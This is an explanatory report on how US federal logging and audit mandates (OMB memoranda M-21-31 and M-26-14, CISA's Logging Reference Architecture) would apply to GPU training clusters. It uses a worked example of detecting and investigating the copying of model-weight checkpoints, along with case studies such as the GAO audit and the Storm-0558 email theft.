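# US Federal Logging and Audit Requirements Applied to AI Training Clusters

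## Background: the logging rules and the parts of an AI cluster

US federal logging requirements specify which computer events government agencies and the firms that run computers for them must record, how long they must keep the records and how they must protect them. Without these records, investigators would find it hard to establish whose account an intruder used, which machines the intruder reached or what the intruder copied.

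Officials wrote most of these rules with office networks, websites and databases in mind. An AI training cluster is built differently, with hundreds or thousands of servers that work together on one job for weeks and share one very fast file store. Each server has several GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are the most valuable thing to steal from a cluster, since anyone who copies them can run the model. Some clusters fall under the federal rules but many do not, and it is far from clear that such rules will work even for those that do.

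### From event to analyst

The basic terms come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards. A log is a record of events. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines an event as an observable occurrence in a computing asset. An audit record, or log entry, is the stored record of one event, including what happened, when, where and under which identity.

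Their guide is a draft. According to NIST's *Log Management* (2021), a web page last updated in November 2025, staff were still working through public comments on it. Kent and Souppaya's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) is therefore the latest finished version. Kent and Souppaya note that logs began mainly as an aid to troubleshooting. Much of what a server logs still concerns failed disks and dropped connections rather than intruders.

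Suppose an engineer logs in to a cluster and copies a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training, to an outside computer. Depending on its settings, the login machine's operating system can record each step, with the time, the machine's name, the account, the program, the file and whether the attempt succeeded. A typical Linux server records the login by default, but it records the opening of a particular file only if an administrator has written a rule for that. Scarfone and Souppaya list configuring these settings among the jobs of system and network administrators, along with synchronizing clocks and setting each machine to forward its entries.

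A small forwarding program then sends the entry over the network to a collector, a server that receives entries from many machines and passes them on. The entry should be forwarded promptly because an intruder who gains administrator rights on the login machine can delete the local copy. The collector sends some entries to a SIEM (security information and event management software), which searches entries from many sources together and raises alerts. The Australian government's guidance, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, separates creating and centralising logs from feeding them to the SIEM. This separation is useful because an organisation may have legal reasons to collect far more logs than its analysts could watch, and the volume of a source such as firewall logs can outweigh its value to analysts.

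The alert goes to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches logs and alerts and responds to incidents. In the engineer's case, a rule might fire because the account had never before moved so large a file off the cluster. An analyst would then want the surrounding log entries to see where the login came from, what else the account did that night, and whether other accounts behaved the same way. How quickly the analyst gets those entries depends on where they are stored. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) calls logs searchable if defenders can run queries and detections on them immediately, and retrievable if someone must first restore them, for instance from an archive. This memorandum, M-26-14, is the logging mandate now in force. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

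A record can pass through every stage of collection and still be of no use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives several reasons in its Logging Reference Architecture (LRA), the guidance on M-26-14 that it published in August 2026. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the data may arrive too late, lack key details, carry unreliable timestamps or have been reduced to a summary. In the engineer's case, if the login machine's clock runs five minutes ahead of the storage server's, the analyst cannot be sure whether the login came before the file read. If the collector keeps only hourly totals, the name of the file is lost. CISA also warns agencies against keeping their only lasting copy in the SIEM, since processing during ingestion can remove detail. Kent and Souppaya gave related advice twenty years earlier, saying that an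 organisation may want to keep the original files as well as the central and interpreted copies if the logs may be needed as evidence.

Recording and keeping everything would avoid some of this, but it would take more staff time and storage. Kent and Souppaya saw the basic problem of log management as balancing limited staff and storage against an endless supply of data. Scarfone and Souppaya advise that more data is not necessarily better, though they acknowledge that some organisations store nearly everything for a short time in case they need it. Choosing what to keep is harder for a cluster than for an office, because when a thousand servers run the same job, one ordinary event, such as the job starting, can produce a thousand nearly identical entries.

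### The layers of rules

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) is the top-level law, and it binds agencies. The U.S. Code's *Information Security* (2022) subchapter includes minimum controls for federal information and systems among the law's purposes. The *CISO Handbook*, a federal guide for agencies' security chiefs, reproduces the passage that makes the head of each agency responsible for protection in proportion to the risk. That responsibility extends to systems that a contractor or another organisation runs on the agency's behalf.

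Congress did not specify which events agencies must log or how many months they must keep the logs. Under Title 44 of the U.S. Code (*Public Printing and Documents*), the director of OMB oversees security policy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, administers it and can issue binding directives to agencies. OMB therefore sets logging policy through memoranda. In May 2021 President Biden ordered a general improvement in federal cybersecurity, and in August OMB issued the logging mandate M-21-31. OMB Director Russell Vought rescinded it on 22 May 2026 and replaced it with M-26-14. Both memoranda require agencies to report a maturity level, a grade for how fully they meet the requirements. The memoranda bind agencies and apply to a contractor only through the agency it works for.

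NIST supplies the technical detail in Special Publication (SP) 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls, whose audit and accountability (AU) family covers logging. In its memoranda, OMB sets what an agency's logs must make visible and how long the agency must keep them, while each AU control describes something an individual system must be able to do, such as protect its audit records from tampering. Agencies have to satisfy both, and NIST's controls can also apply to systems outside government. According to Eastern Michigan University's *Federal Information Security Management Act* page, FISMA duties mostly reach the university as conditions of grants or contracts. An outside system that holds federal information then has to pass an assessment against the same NIST criteria as a government-owned one.

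The controls apply to cloud services through FedRAMP, the General Services Administration programme that authorises these services for government use. Its requirements matter to a provider for any service it wants to sell to federal customers.

RAND, a research organisation, proposed the security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, to rank a developer's protections by how capable an attacker they can withstand. The levels are voluntary and have no legal force.

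### Which clusters M-26-14 covers

M-26-14 applies to every information system that an agency, or a third party acting on its behalf, owns or operates, except national security systems. Congress defined these as systems used for intelligence work, cryptology related to national security, military command, or weapons; systems critical to a military or intelligence mission; and systems protected at all times because their information is classified. Systems for payroll and other routine administration do not count as critical to a mission.

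M-26-14 also excludes certain defence and intelligence systems, which it identifies by reference to a passage of FISMA. That passage covers systems with information whose theft, alteration or loss would have "a debilitating impact" on the mission of the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency. On a plain reading, M-26-14 still applies to less important Pentagon systems. Congress assigned OMB's authority over the excluded systems to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

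The phrase "on the agency's behalf" is ambiguous for the national laboratories, where contractors run large computing clusters for the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE's *Federal Information System* definition includes contractor systems that serve a federal function. It excludes systems of the management and operating contractors that run the laboratories if those systems meet a separate definition of a contractor information system. One machine at a laboratory could therefore count as federal while a similar one does not. But the definition comes from DOE's own directives, and OMB does not have to interpret its memorandum the same way.

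M-26-14 does not apply to a private company that trains its own model on its own cluster for its own business, because the company is not an agency and does not act for one. This is true however valuable the model's weights are. If the company sells to the government, it can take on contractual duties for the systems that serve the government. Otherwise, it can use the federal rules as a voluntary benchmark. NIST lets anyone use its guides, and Zorz notes that CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to measure their own logging plans against the LRA.

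### Low, moderate and high impact

The protection a federal system needs depends on how much harm a failure would cause. Under NIST's standard FIPS 199, an agency rates that harm separately for confidentiality (keeping information from unauthorised people), integrity (preventing improper changes to it) and availability (keeping it accessible to those who need it). The rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The system takes the highest of its three ratings, so a single "high" makes it a high-impact system. This rating determines its baseline, the set of SP 800-53 controls it must have. Vought also told CISA to emphasise high-impact systems when it set priorities in the LRA.

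Suppose a civilian agency uses a cluster to train a model that finds weaknesses in power-grid software. An outage of a few days would do little more than delay the work, so the agency might rate availability low. But an attacker who stole the weights could use them against the grid, so the agency might well rate confidentiality high, which would make the whole cluster high-impact. The same hardware running climate simulations on public data could rate low or moderate, because the rating does not depend on the number of GPUs or the price of the machine.

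### The four zones of a cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a high-performance computer into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. It is meant as a conceptual guide to supercomputers in general, not a checklist. It mentions training AI models on GPUs as one use, and a training cluster has the same four zones. Each zone's function determines whether it holds model weights.

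Users enter through the access zone, the only zone connected directly to outside networks. It contains login nodes, where users type commands and submit jobs, and data transfer nodes, which move files in and out. Sites often keep conventional firewalls out of the transfer path because they slow transfers. The weights are not stored permanently in this zone, but they pass through it whenever someone downloads a checkpoint. A user on a login node can often open the checkpoint files directly, because the node has access to the shared file system.

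Administrators run the cluster from the management zone. Its servers host the scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that assigns jobs to machines, and the services for identity, configuration and timekeeping. They also collect the cluster's logs and forward the relevant ones to a SIEM, which may be outside the cluster. This zone would not normally store weights, but it controls the machines that do. The scheduler has high privileges, which it uses to act on behalf of users. Guo and colleagues also warn that, depending on configuration, administrator rights on one compute node may be equivalent to administrator rights across the system. An intruder who took over the management zone could probably reach the weights and then tamper with the records of that access.

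The computing zone contains the servers that run jobs, called compute nodes, and one or more fast networks, such as InfiniBand, that connect them. During training, the live weights are in GPU memory and change at every step. A large model's weights do not fit on one GPU, so the training software splits them across many. Two features of this zone matter for logging. Nodes often read and write one another's memory directly, which can bypass the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its protections. Some compute nodes also have no disk, so they cannot keep a log locally through a restart.

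The job periodically writes the weights to the data storage zone as a checkpoint, so that it can resume from there after a crash. The zone's main component is a parallel file system, which spreads storage over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once, at up to terabytes per second. Some clusters add a burst buffer, a fast intermediate store. If the buffer is alongside each compute node, a checkpoint also spends some time in the computing zone. Developers can move checkpoints they want to keep to slower campaign or archival storage, where files stay for years or decades.

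A checkpoint is a more convenient target than the live weights because anyone with permission can copy its files with an ordinary command. Most file systems that store checkpoints rely on the operating systems of connected machines to enforce access rules. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to mount the file system would have complete control of all the data in it.

Systems of this type range from a few compute nodes to tens of thousands. The requirements are easier to test on a cluster of definite size, so the example here is a cluster with 8,000 GPUs. Each compute node has eight GPUs and counts as one machine. The example does not describe a real site, and the proportions at a real site would differ.

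| Part of the cluster | Machines | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Access zone: login nodes | 10 | 0.8% |
| Management zone: management servers | 20 | 1.7% |
| Computing zone: compute nodes | 1,000 | 83.3% |
| Data storage zone: storage servers | 70 | 5.8% |
| Networks within and between the zones: switches | 100 | 8.3% |
| Total | 1,200 | 100% |

Under a rule that measures coverage by counting machines, an operator could cover 83% of this cluster by collecting logs from the compute nodes alone. The operator would then have no logs from the machines where people log in or the servers that hold the checkpoints.

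## The 2021 mandate, M-21-31: what it required and how agencies fared

M-21-31, in force from August 2021 to May 2026, measured compliance by whether an agency kept the required types of log, not by counting machines. An agency reached a given level only when all of its components kept all the logs required for that level. Two years after M-21-31 came out, most large agencies had not reached the lowest passing level.

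### The SolarWinds intrusion

SolarWinds sold software that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. Foreign hackers began breaching the company's network in September 2019, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). They hid malicious code in SolarWinds software updates sent out from March 2020, and the campaign was not discovered until December 2020. By then, an agency that deleted its logs after three months would have had no record of the intruders' first weeks on its network.

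Shalanda Young, then OMB's acting director, signed the memorandum, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). It cited SolarWinds as a reason agencies needed to see more of what happened on their systems before, during and after an attack. The memorandum covered systems on an agency's own premises and those hosted by a cloud provider. It emphasized central access, so that a department's top-level SOC could see logs from every bureau beneath it.

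### Tiers and criticality levels

M-21-31 ranked each type of log by its usefulness for detecting threats, from criticality 0 for the most useful to criticality 3 for the least. It also graded agencies by event logging (EL) tier, but on that scale higher numbers were better, from EL0 for failure to EL3 for full compliance.

| Tier | Logs the agency had to keep | Central access | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
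| EL0, not effective | Criticality 0 logs missing or incomplete | None required | None |
| EL1, basic | Criticality 0 | Each component gathers its own logs centrally | August 2022 (12 months) |
| EL2, intermediate | Criticality 0, 1 and 2 | Top-level SOC can see criticality 0 and 1 | February 2023 (18 months) |
| EL3, advanced | All | Top-level SOC can see everything | August 2023 (24 months) |

An agency had to do a large part of the work before it could leave EL0, because criticality 0 was a broad category. It included records of accounts and credentials, the network's address and name lookups, operating system logs from Windows, Apple and Linux machines, and the main logs from the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. Criticality 1 added antivirus software, vulnerability scans, databases, virtual machines and phones. Criticality 2 added ordinary applications and email filtering, and criticality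 3 added mainframes and software updates.

M-21-31 ranks firewall logs twice, in a general list at criticality 0 and in more detail at criticality 1, so an agency could have read the deadline for them as either 12 or 18 months.

The higher tiers required more than collecting logs. For EL2, an agency had to publish the structure of the logs its own software produced. For EL3, it needed automated incident response playbooks and user behaviour analytics, which is software that models each account's normal behaviour and raises an alert when the account departs from it. The alerts had to cover stolen credentials, improper access to assets and movement from one machine to another, all of which a defender would want to detect on a training cluster.

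### Record contents, protection and retention

Each record needed an accurate timestamp, a device identifier, a session or transaction number, source and destination internet addresses, a status code and a response time, wherever these applied. It also needed the username and the command executed "where appropriate". This list suits a web server better than a file system, though an investigator would need the username and command after someone copied a checkpoint. Timestamps had to be precise to the millisecond, and agencies had to get the time from GPS or, failing that, from NIST's authenticated time service.

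Agencies had to forward records in near real time over encrypted connections and be able to replay the original log later. They also had to compute hashes (short digital fingerprints) of closed log files and check them periodically to detect later changes. An alert had to go out immediately if logging stopped unexpectedly, because an intruder could otherwise switch logging off and leave a gap that nobody noticed until an investigation. CISA and the FBI could request logs on their own timetable, which might mean near-real-time access.

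The standard retention period was 12 months in active storage, where analysts could readily use the logs, and 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower. M-21-31 did not specify whether the 18 months began when the 12 ended, which would make the total 30 months. Google Cloud logs needed only six months in active storage.

A log's criticality determined how soon an agency had to start keeping it, but had almost no effect on how long the agency had to retain it. Agencies had to retain logs of changes to a spam filter's dictionary (criticality 3) for as long as records of administrators' accounts (criticality 0). This seems to me the weakest part of the design, because the least useful logs cost as much per byte to keep as the most useful ones.

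Full packet capture, a complete copy of the traffic on a network, was the main exception. Agencies had to keep it for only 72 hours, but on a GPU network that would still be a lot of data. A single link running at 400 gigabits per second, a common speed for such networks, carries about 13 petabytes in 72 hours, and a cluster has thousands of these links. Young did not specify where on a network agencies had to capture traffic, so an agency could perhaps have captured only the traffic entering and leaving the cluster.

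### What the list covered on a training cluster

Appendix C of the memorandum, the list of required logs, has rows for smartphones, mainframes and spam filters. It names no GPUs, job schedulers, high-speed fabrics such as InfiniBand, or parallel file systems. Parts of a cluster still fell under more general rows, and the closest matches are these:

| Part of the cluster | Closest entry in Appendix C | Criticality |
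|---|---|---|
| Login and compute nodes | Linux: logins, file access, processes, firmware versions | 0 |
| Kubernetes | Container orchestration: audit log, account access, resource allocation | 2 |
| Slurm | General applications: logins, file access, transactions | 2 |
| InfiniBand switches | Network devices: flow logs, routing changes | 0 |
| Parallel file system | Linux: access through NFS "or equivalent" | 0 |
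| Checkpoints in cloud storage | Cloud: file access logs and file hashes | 0 |

M-21-31 provided good coverage of the people who log in to a cluster. A login node is a Linux server, and the Linux row required logs of successful and failed logins, use of administrator privileges, and transfers of data to remote hosts. Two other rows, both at criticality 1, required records of logins, privileged commands and attempts at unauthorised access to critical files on any system that the list did not specify. The mandate therefore covered schedulers and storage servers even if the list did not name them.

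Coverage of the weights depended on where they were stored. The list explicitly required S3 access logs for a checkpoint in an Amazon S3 bucket. If the same checkpoint was on a parallel file system, the requirement rested on the words "or equivalent" after NFS, an older and simpler way of sharing files over a network, and on a general entry for "file and object access". Read literally, that entry required a record every time any of a thousand compute nodes opened any file, but a looser reading let an administrator choose which files to log. Young gave no guidance on which reading was right for such a cluster.

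M-21-31's requirements fit worst inside the computing zone. The required network fields were IP addresses, which traffic between GPU nodes may not carry. Job records, which show who ran what on which nodes, would be among the most useful logs in an investigation, but the memorandum covered Slurm's job records only if one treated a job as an application "transaction". The memorandum suited Kubernetes better because it let agencies rely on monitoring in the orchestration layer if that layer properly restricted what containers could do.

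### CISA's advice on what to do first

Young told agencies to start with high-impact systems and high value assets, the government's term for its most important information and systems. Within those, the criticality levels determined which log types came first. An agency still had dozens of log types to collect in the first year.

CISA released further guidance in December 2022, after the EL1 deadline had passed. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) described it as help in prioritising parts of a potentially costly and resource-intensive job. According to GAO, the guidance addressed the order in which agencies might deploy, collect and store logs, and was also meant to help OMB and CISA track agencies' progress. Even so, the Department of Health and Human Services told GAO in late 2023 that it would benefit from updated guidance identifying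 the logs CISA considered critical to incident response.

### The audit of December 2023

GAO examined 23 large civilian agencies, excluding the Department of Defense because the requirements did not apply to it. From January 2022 to December 2023, the auditors reviewed agencies' gap analyses and implementation plans, sent out a questionnaire on incident preparation, and interviewed officials. The tier counts came from their analysis of OMB's information, so they measure compliance rather than how well agencies detected intruders.

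Three of the 23 agencies had reached EL3 by the August 2023 deadline: the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Of the other 20, 17 were still at EL0 and three were at EL1. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work that had begun before the memorandum, such as consolidating security operations centres. The National Science Foundation credited close work with its SIEM supplier and a better licence.

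These figures make agencies look worse than they were. Officials complained of an "all or nothing" rule, under which a few unfinished systems kept a whole department at a lower tier. One agency had met 98 percent of the EL1 requirements but was still at EL0. The tiers are also a poor measure of how well an agency can handle an attack in general. For fiscal year 2022, inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, rated the Department of Justice's incident response processes at 5 out of 5 and the State Department's at 4, yet both departments were at EL0 a year later.

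The auditors grouped the obstacles to incident response as a whole into three:

- **Staff.** Sixteen of 24 agencies (Defense was included in this count) needed more people for incident response. One official expected to have to triple the size of a team to store and analyse the extra data.
- **Technical problems with logging.** Twelve agencies pointed to gaps in their technology or to complex older systems, and 17 needed more storage.
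- **Sharing of threat intelligence.** Fourteen agencies had trouble with classified information, and 13 with information that was late or of poor quality.

Seventeen agencies cited funding or resource constraints as an obstacle to meeting the logging requirements. Officials said two years was too short to secure budgets for the staff, licences and tools. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years without extra money for contractors.

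One agency was collecting over 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year, and an official there estimated that full compliance with M-21-31 would require 70 terabytes a day. At that rate, 12 months of logs would take up about 26 petabytes of active storage before compression, up from 2.6. This is one official's estimate, and another agency was already collecting almost 15 terabytes a day. But even if the estimate is well off, the cost of complying would still be a serious problem, because a tenfold increase is so large.

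Two of the replies are somewhat relevant to clusters. The Department of Energy, which includes the national laboratories, promised compliance "where technically feasible" by 2028, five years after the deadline. NASA said that data from its uniquely designed systems was difficult to integrate. Neither reply singled out supercomputers, so they are at most a hint that unusual machines were part of the problem.

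### The theft of State Department email

Compliance matters partly because the logs can help, and the best evidence of this comes from the summer of 2023, when Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators linked to China, broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that reviewed major cyber incidents, reconstructed the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

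The group had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft used to confirm the identity of people logging in, so it could forge proof of identity for almost any account. It entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

State was the first to notice the intrusion. On 15 June its SOC saw anomalies in access to its mail systems, and the next day a custom rule, which staff called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to individual mailboxes. State could write the rule only because it had bought a premium licence; customers without one could not see the log. Although the alerts could have reflected normal activity and the rule had produced false alarms before, State's analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that Friday. Microsoft had not detected the intrusion itself,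 and it notified the Commerce Department, another victim, a week later.

M-21-31 did cover this kind of log. Its criticality 0 entry for Microsoft's cloud specified audit logs with "Advanced Audit Features", an earlier name for the premium service. OMB had picked out a log that proved very important, even though many customers would have had to pay extra for it. State was at EL0 when it caught the hackers, and its tier made no visible difference. It caught them because it had this one well-chosen log, a rule that someone had written for it, and analysts who followed up a doubtful alert.

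The case also shows the limits of detecting intrusions through logs. The hackers had been reading mail since at least 15 May, a month before anyone noticed. They may have started earlier, but the date is uncertain because Microsoft's standard practice was to keep the relevant logs for 30 days.

A more troubling gap is that, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how or when it had lost the key. Its engineers worked through 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained it. At one point the company publicly named a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails, as the probable source. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had no evidence or logs showing that the key had ever been in such a file or that anyone had taken it from one. Model weights, like a signing key, can be stolen by copying them and leaving the original in place, so without a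 record of the copying the owner may never learn how it happened.

The board recommended that cloud providers provide a minimum standard of audit logging by default and at no extra charge. CISA later announced that Microsoft had opened its upgraded logs to government cloud customers. According to Federal News Network, the rollout began in 2024 with a handful of agencies and eventually reached all of them.

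### A red-team exercise that nobody noticed

Having logs does not ensure that an agency will detect an intrusion, as a CISA exercise from the same year showed. In early 2023 CISA's red team, which attacks organisations to test their defences, broke into a large civilian agency without warning its defenders and imitated the methods of a hostile state. CISA reported in a public advisory that the defenders failed to detect the team throughout this unannounced phase, which ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* put at five months.

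The team deliberately left the system logs intact, so the evidence remained. A bug in the team's software sent 8 gigabytes of traffic across the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. Some logs also lacked detail. By default, one set of servers recorded the name of each program that ran but not its location or the options given to it, so a malicious copy and the genuine program produced identical entries. This is a good argument for Young's requirement to record the command executed, provided that "command" means the whole command line.

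CISA concluded that the agency had not collected, retained or analysed its logs effectively. The agency could establish the full extent of the break-in only by combining logs from individual machines, the internal network, outgoing connections and the login systems, which supports M-21-31's emphasis on central access. But CISA also blamed slow bureaucracy, scattered teams and a reliance on lists of known threats, which more storage would not have fixed. CISA did not name the agency, so outsiders cannot check which tier it had reached or whether agencies at higher tiers would have done better.

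### Why OMB withdrew it

The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Labor had expected to finish catching up with the mandate by the autumn of 2024. In May 2026, GAO still listed all 19 of its recommendations on event logging as open, including those for these two agencies. None of the agencies had provided enough evidence to close them, though some may have made progress without proving it.

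When Vought rescinded the memorandum that month, he credited it with improving agencies' basic capabilities but argued that some of its requirements, such as retaining vast quantities of data "without clear utility", had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network added that agencies needed new tools with AI and machine learning to make sense of the growing data. M-26-14 directs agencies to set priorities by risk and shortens the minimum retention period.

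The complaint about feasibility is well supported, since 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline and many of them could not pay for the storage. The complaint about utility is harder to judge. Keeping spam-filter changes for as long as administrators' logins was surely wasteful. But after SolarWinds and the stolen Microsoft key, investigators had to look for traces of events many months old, and it is hard to predict which old logs they will need. Vought gave no figures on how often investigators had used logs more than a year old, which would be the most direct evidence on whether agencies needed to keep them.

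## The 2026 mandate, M-26-14, and how it would score a GPU cluster

Unlike M-21-31, M-26-14 does not list log types. It describes what defenders must be able to do with their logs and leaves each agency to work out which logs that requires. This makes it easier to apply to a supercomputer. But it grades each system partly by the share of its machines that supply logs, which is a poor measure for a cluster where five out of six machines are compute nodes.

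### Two objectives and eleven activities

Vought told agencies to organise their logging around two objectives. Continuous event monitoring (CEM) means watching activity in real time, flagging anything unusual and responding promptly, which is usually a SOC's job. Threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics (THIRF) means reconstructing what an intruder did after a known or suspected break-in, and recovering from it. CEM needs logs that arrive quickly, while THIRF depends more on logs that go back far enough, and come from enough different machines, to trace the intruder's path.

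Both objectives apply to every system within the memorandum's scope, including any internet-of-things (IoT) devices, such as networked sensors, and operational technology (OT), meaning computers that control physical equipment. If an agency treats a cluster's cooling and power controllers as part of the cluster, it has to log those too.

At a minimum, agencies must collect logs that support eleven activities. The memorandum does not mention GPU clusters, so the right-hand column below is only one reading of where an investigator would look after someone copied a checkpoint.

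| Activity the logs must support | Where to look on a cluster |
|---|---|
| Determine the identity behind an operation | Login nodes; identity service in the management zone |
| Determine network addresses, protocols, ports and session details | Login nodes; switches |
| Identify data that someone accessed, modified or destroyed | Storage servers, or the machines that open files on them |
| Identify actions that change privilege levels | Management servers; any Linux machine |
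| Identify changes to the infrastructure, such as new or missing machines | Configuration service; scheduler |
| Monitor suspicious activity that security tools report | Any machine that runs such a tool |
| Hunt for known indicators of compromise | All machines |
| Hunt for anomalous system or user activity | Login nodes; scheduler |
| Determine how much data, and of what types, an incident affected | Storage servers |
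| Determine how the attacker got in and moved between machines | Login nodes; management servers; internal network |
| Generate automated alerts for all of the above | SIEM |

(An indicator of compromise is a trace, such as a file's fingerprint or an internet address, that investigators have linked to an earlier attack.)

The third activity settles whether parallel file systems are covered. M-21-31 covered them only under a stretched reading of "or equivalent", but M-26-14 requires records of access to data in any kind of storage. An agency must still decide whether to log access to every file or only the important ones, but it now makes that decision explicitly in its own plan.

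Most of the places in the right-hand column are login, management or storage servers, which make up 100 of the example cluster's 1,200 machines.

### Six months searchable, twelve months retrievable

M-26-14 requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. Both periods start when a log is created, so the minimum total is 12 months, compared with a possible 30 under M-21-31. For the agency whose official estimated 70 terabytes of logs a day, 30 months of logs would take up about 64 petabytes. Twelve months would take up about 26 petabytes, half of it searchable, and less if the agency stops collecting useless logs.

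The new memorandum also drops the requirements for full packet capture and for timestamps precise to the millisecond. Clocks must still synchronise to a traceable time source through the Network Time Protocol or an equivalent.

These periods would have been long enough for most victims of the SolarWinds intrusion. The malicious updates went out for about nine months before anyone discovered them, so an agency would still have had all its logs, with the first three months in an archive. SolarWinds itself would have needed longer retention, because the hackers began breaching its network about 15 months before the discovery. The theft of model weights could easily go unnoticed for that long. The owner might learn of it only when the model turned up somewhere else, and by then the login records could be gone. Vought told CISA to recommend retention practices that go beyond the minimum. An agency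 with a cluster could start by keeping logs longer for the login and management servers, which are only 30 machines in the example.

Agencies may keep logs in several places as long as the top-level SOC can readily access them. They can send logs to a SIEM or another central store, give analysts access to logs where they already are, or combine these approaches. This suits a cluster well because the operator can leave the bulkiest logs on nearby storage and let the SOC query them there. In FedScoop's *Logging has entered the AI era*, John Harmon, an executive at Elastic, which sells log-search software, argues that central access matters more than central storage. He points out that the dashboard for CISA's monitoring programme has worked this way for years with data from almost 100 agencies.

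### The maturity model

The memorandum grades each information system on five elements. A system that does not meet Level 1 on an element is at Level 0 for it.

| Element | Level 1 (initial) | Level 2 (intermediate) | Level 3 (advanced) | Level 4 (optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory visibility: share of the system's assets in a central inventory | 70% | 80%, with daily updates | 90%, with daily updates | 95%, with daily updates |
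| Collection coverage: share of assets in the inventory whose required logs are searchable and retrievable | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Collection operations: share of baseline logging requirements with actionable alerts | Under 50% | 50–70% | 70% or more | 95% or more |
| Data retention | 6 months retrievable | 12 months retrievable | 3 months searchable, 12 retrievable | 6 months searchable, 12 retrievable |
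| Log management | Storage only | Encryption at rest | Encryption at rest and in transit; regular hashing | Encryption; temporary access only when needed; regular review of permissions; two approvals to retire logs |

The system's overall level is the lowest of the five. If a cluster's operator reaches Level 4 on everything except alerts, and has alerts for six of the eleven activities (55%), the whole cluster is at Level 2.

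This is strict for a single system but could be more lenient than M-21-31 for a whole department. An agency reports the percentage of its systems at each level, so a few unfinished systems no longer have to lower the rating of the rest. The effect depends on how OMB interprets its deadlines. Vought requires agencies to achieve each level "across all elements of the maturity model" by a certain date but doesn't specify what share of their systems must reach it. If OMB expects every system to meet the deadline, agencies will again face the "all or nothing" rule that officials complained about.

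Level 3 is the highest level with a deadline, and it is weaker than the baseline in two respects. The more obvious one is retention: Level 3 requires logs to be searchable for three months, while the baseline requires six. An agency that kept logs searchable for only three months could therefore report Level 3 on time and still violate the baseline requirement. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, warns that the two requirements are easy to confuse and advises agencies to design for the baseline. Barmettler's company, Swish, sells M-26-14 readiness assessments, but the discrepancy is plain in the memorandum itself.

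The other discrepancy is that the baseline requires alerts for all ten remaining activities, but Level 3 can be reached by meeting 70% of the baseline requirements. If each of the eleven activities counts as one requirement, eight are enough. The three without alerts could be access to data, the quantity of data affected and unusual user activity, which are the most likely to reveal that someone is copying model weights.

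Level 1 sets its threshold for alerts at "<50%", which is a maximum where one would expect a minimum. This is probably a drafting error, but as written, a system with hardly any alerts would seem to qualify for Level 1 on that element.

### The Logging Reference Architecture

CISA published the LRA on 20 August 2026, the last day the memorandum allowed. The LRA has more force than ordinary guidance because agencies must follow it by the memorandum's deadlines.

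According to Barmettler, the LRA sets out decisions for agencies to make and does not prescribe products. CISA wants an agency to start with what its defenders need to achieve, then work out what data they need, how to move and protect it, and how to check that it all works. The agency should also specify in its plan how quickly logs must arrive, and compare its monitoring with a catalogue of attackers' known techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK. This is a good way to plan for a cluster, because asking "could we tell who copied a checkpoint?" will lead an operator quickly to the storage and login servers. An operator who started by listing the logs its machines produce would probably begin with a thousand compute nodes.

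In addition to searchable and retrievable logs, CISA defines a third category, immutable logs, which nobody can alter and investigators can use as evidence. Zorz reports that CISA considers the choice among the three one of the most important storage decisions, with a direct effect on cost. Checkpoint access logs are an obvious candidate for immutable storage, because an intruder who controls the management zone could tamper with ordinary logs. CISA also warns that a compromise of the logging system can disable detection and corrupt evidence.

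According to ExtraHop's *Beyond the LRA* (2026), CISA tells agencies not to reduce network records to "coarse summaries" that would not let an investigator reconstruct an intruder's path. ExtraHop adds that CISA considers logs and monitoring software on individual machines insufficient for following an intruder from one machine to another. ExtraHop sells network monitoring, so it has an interest in that emphasis. Still, avoiding coarse summaries makes sense at the edge of a cluster, where an hourly total might show that several terabytes left but not which session carried them.

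Barmettler reports that for devices that cannot produce their own logs, CISA suggests collecting records at a gateway, monitoring the network around the device, or storing records temporarily and forwarding them later. CISA was addressing IoT and OT devices, but an operator could use similar methods for a storage appliance with little logging.

#### What the LRA covers on AI

The LRA covers AI both as a tool for defenders and as something to log. Vought had asked only for the first, a discussion of how AI could improve monitoring and investigation. For that use, according to Zorz, CISA treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. Agencies should preserve the link between the output and the original records, and a person should review any action with serious consequences.

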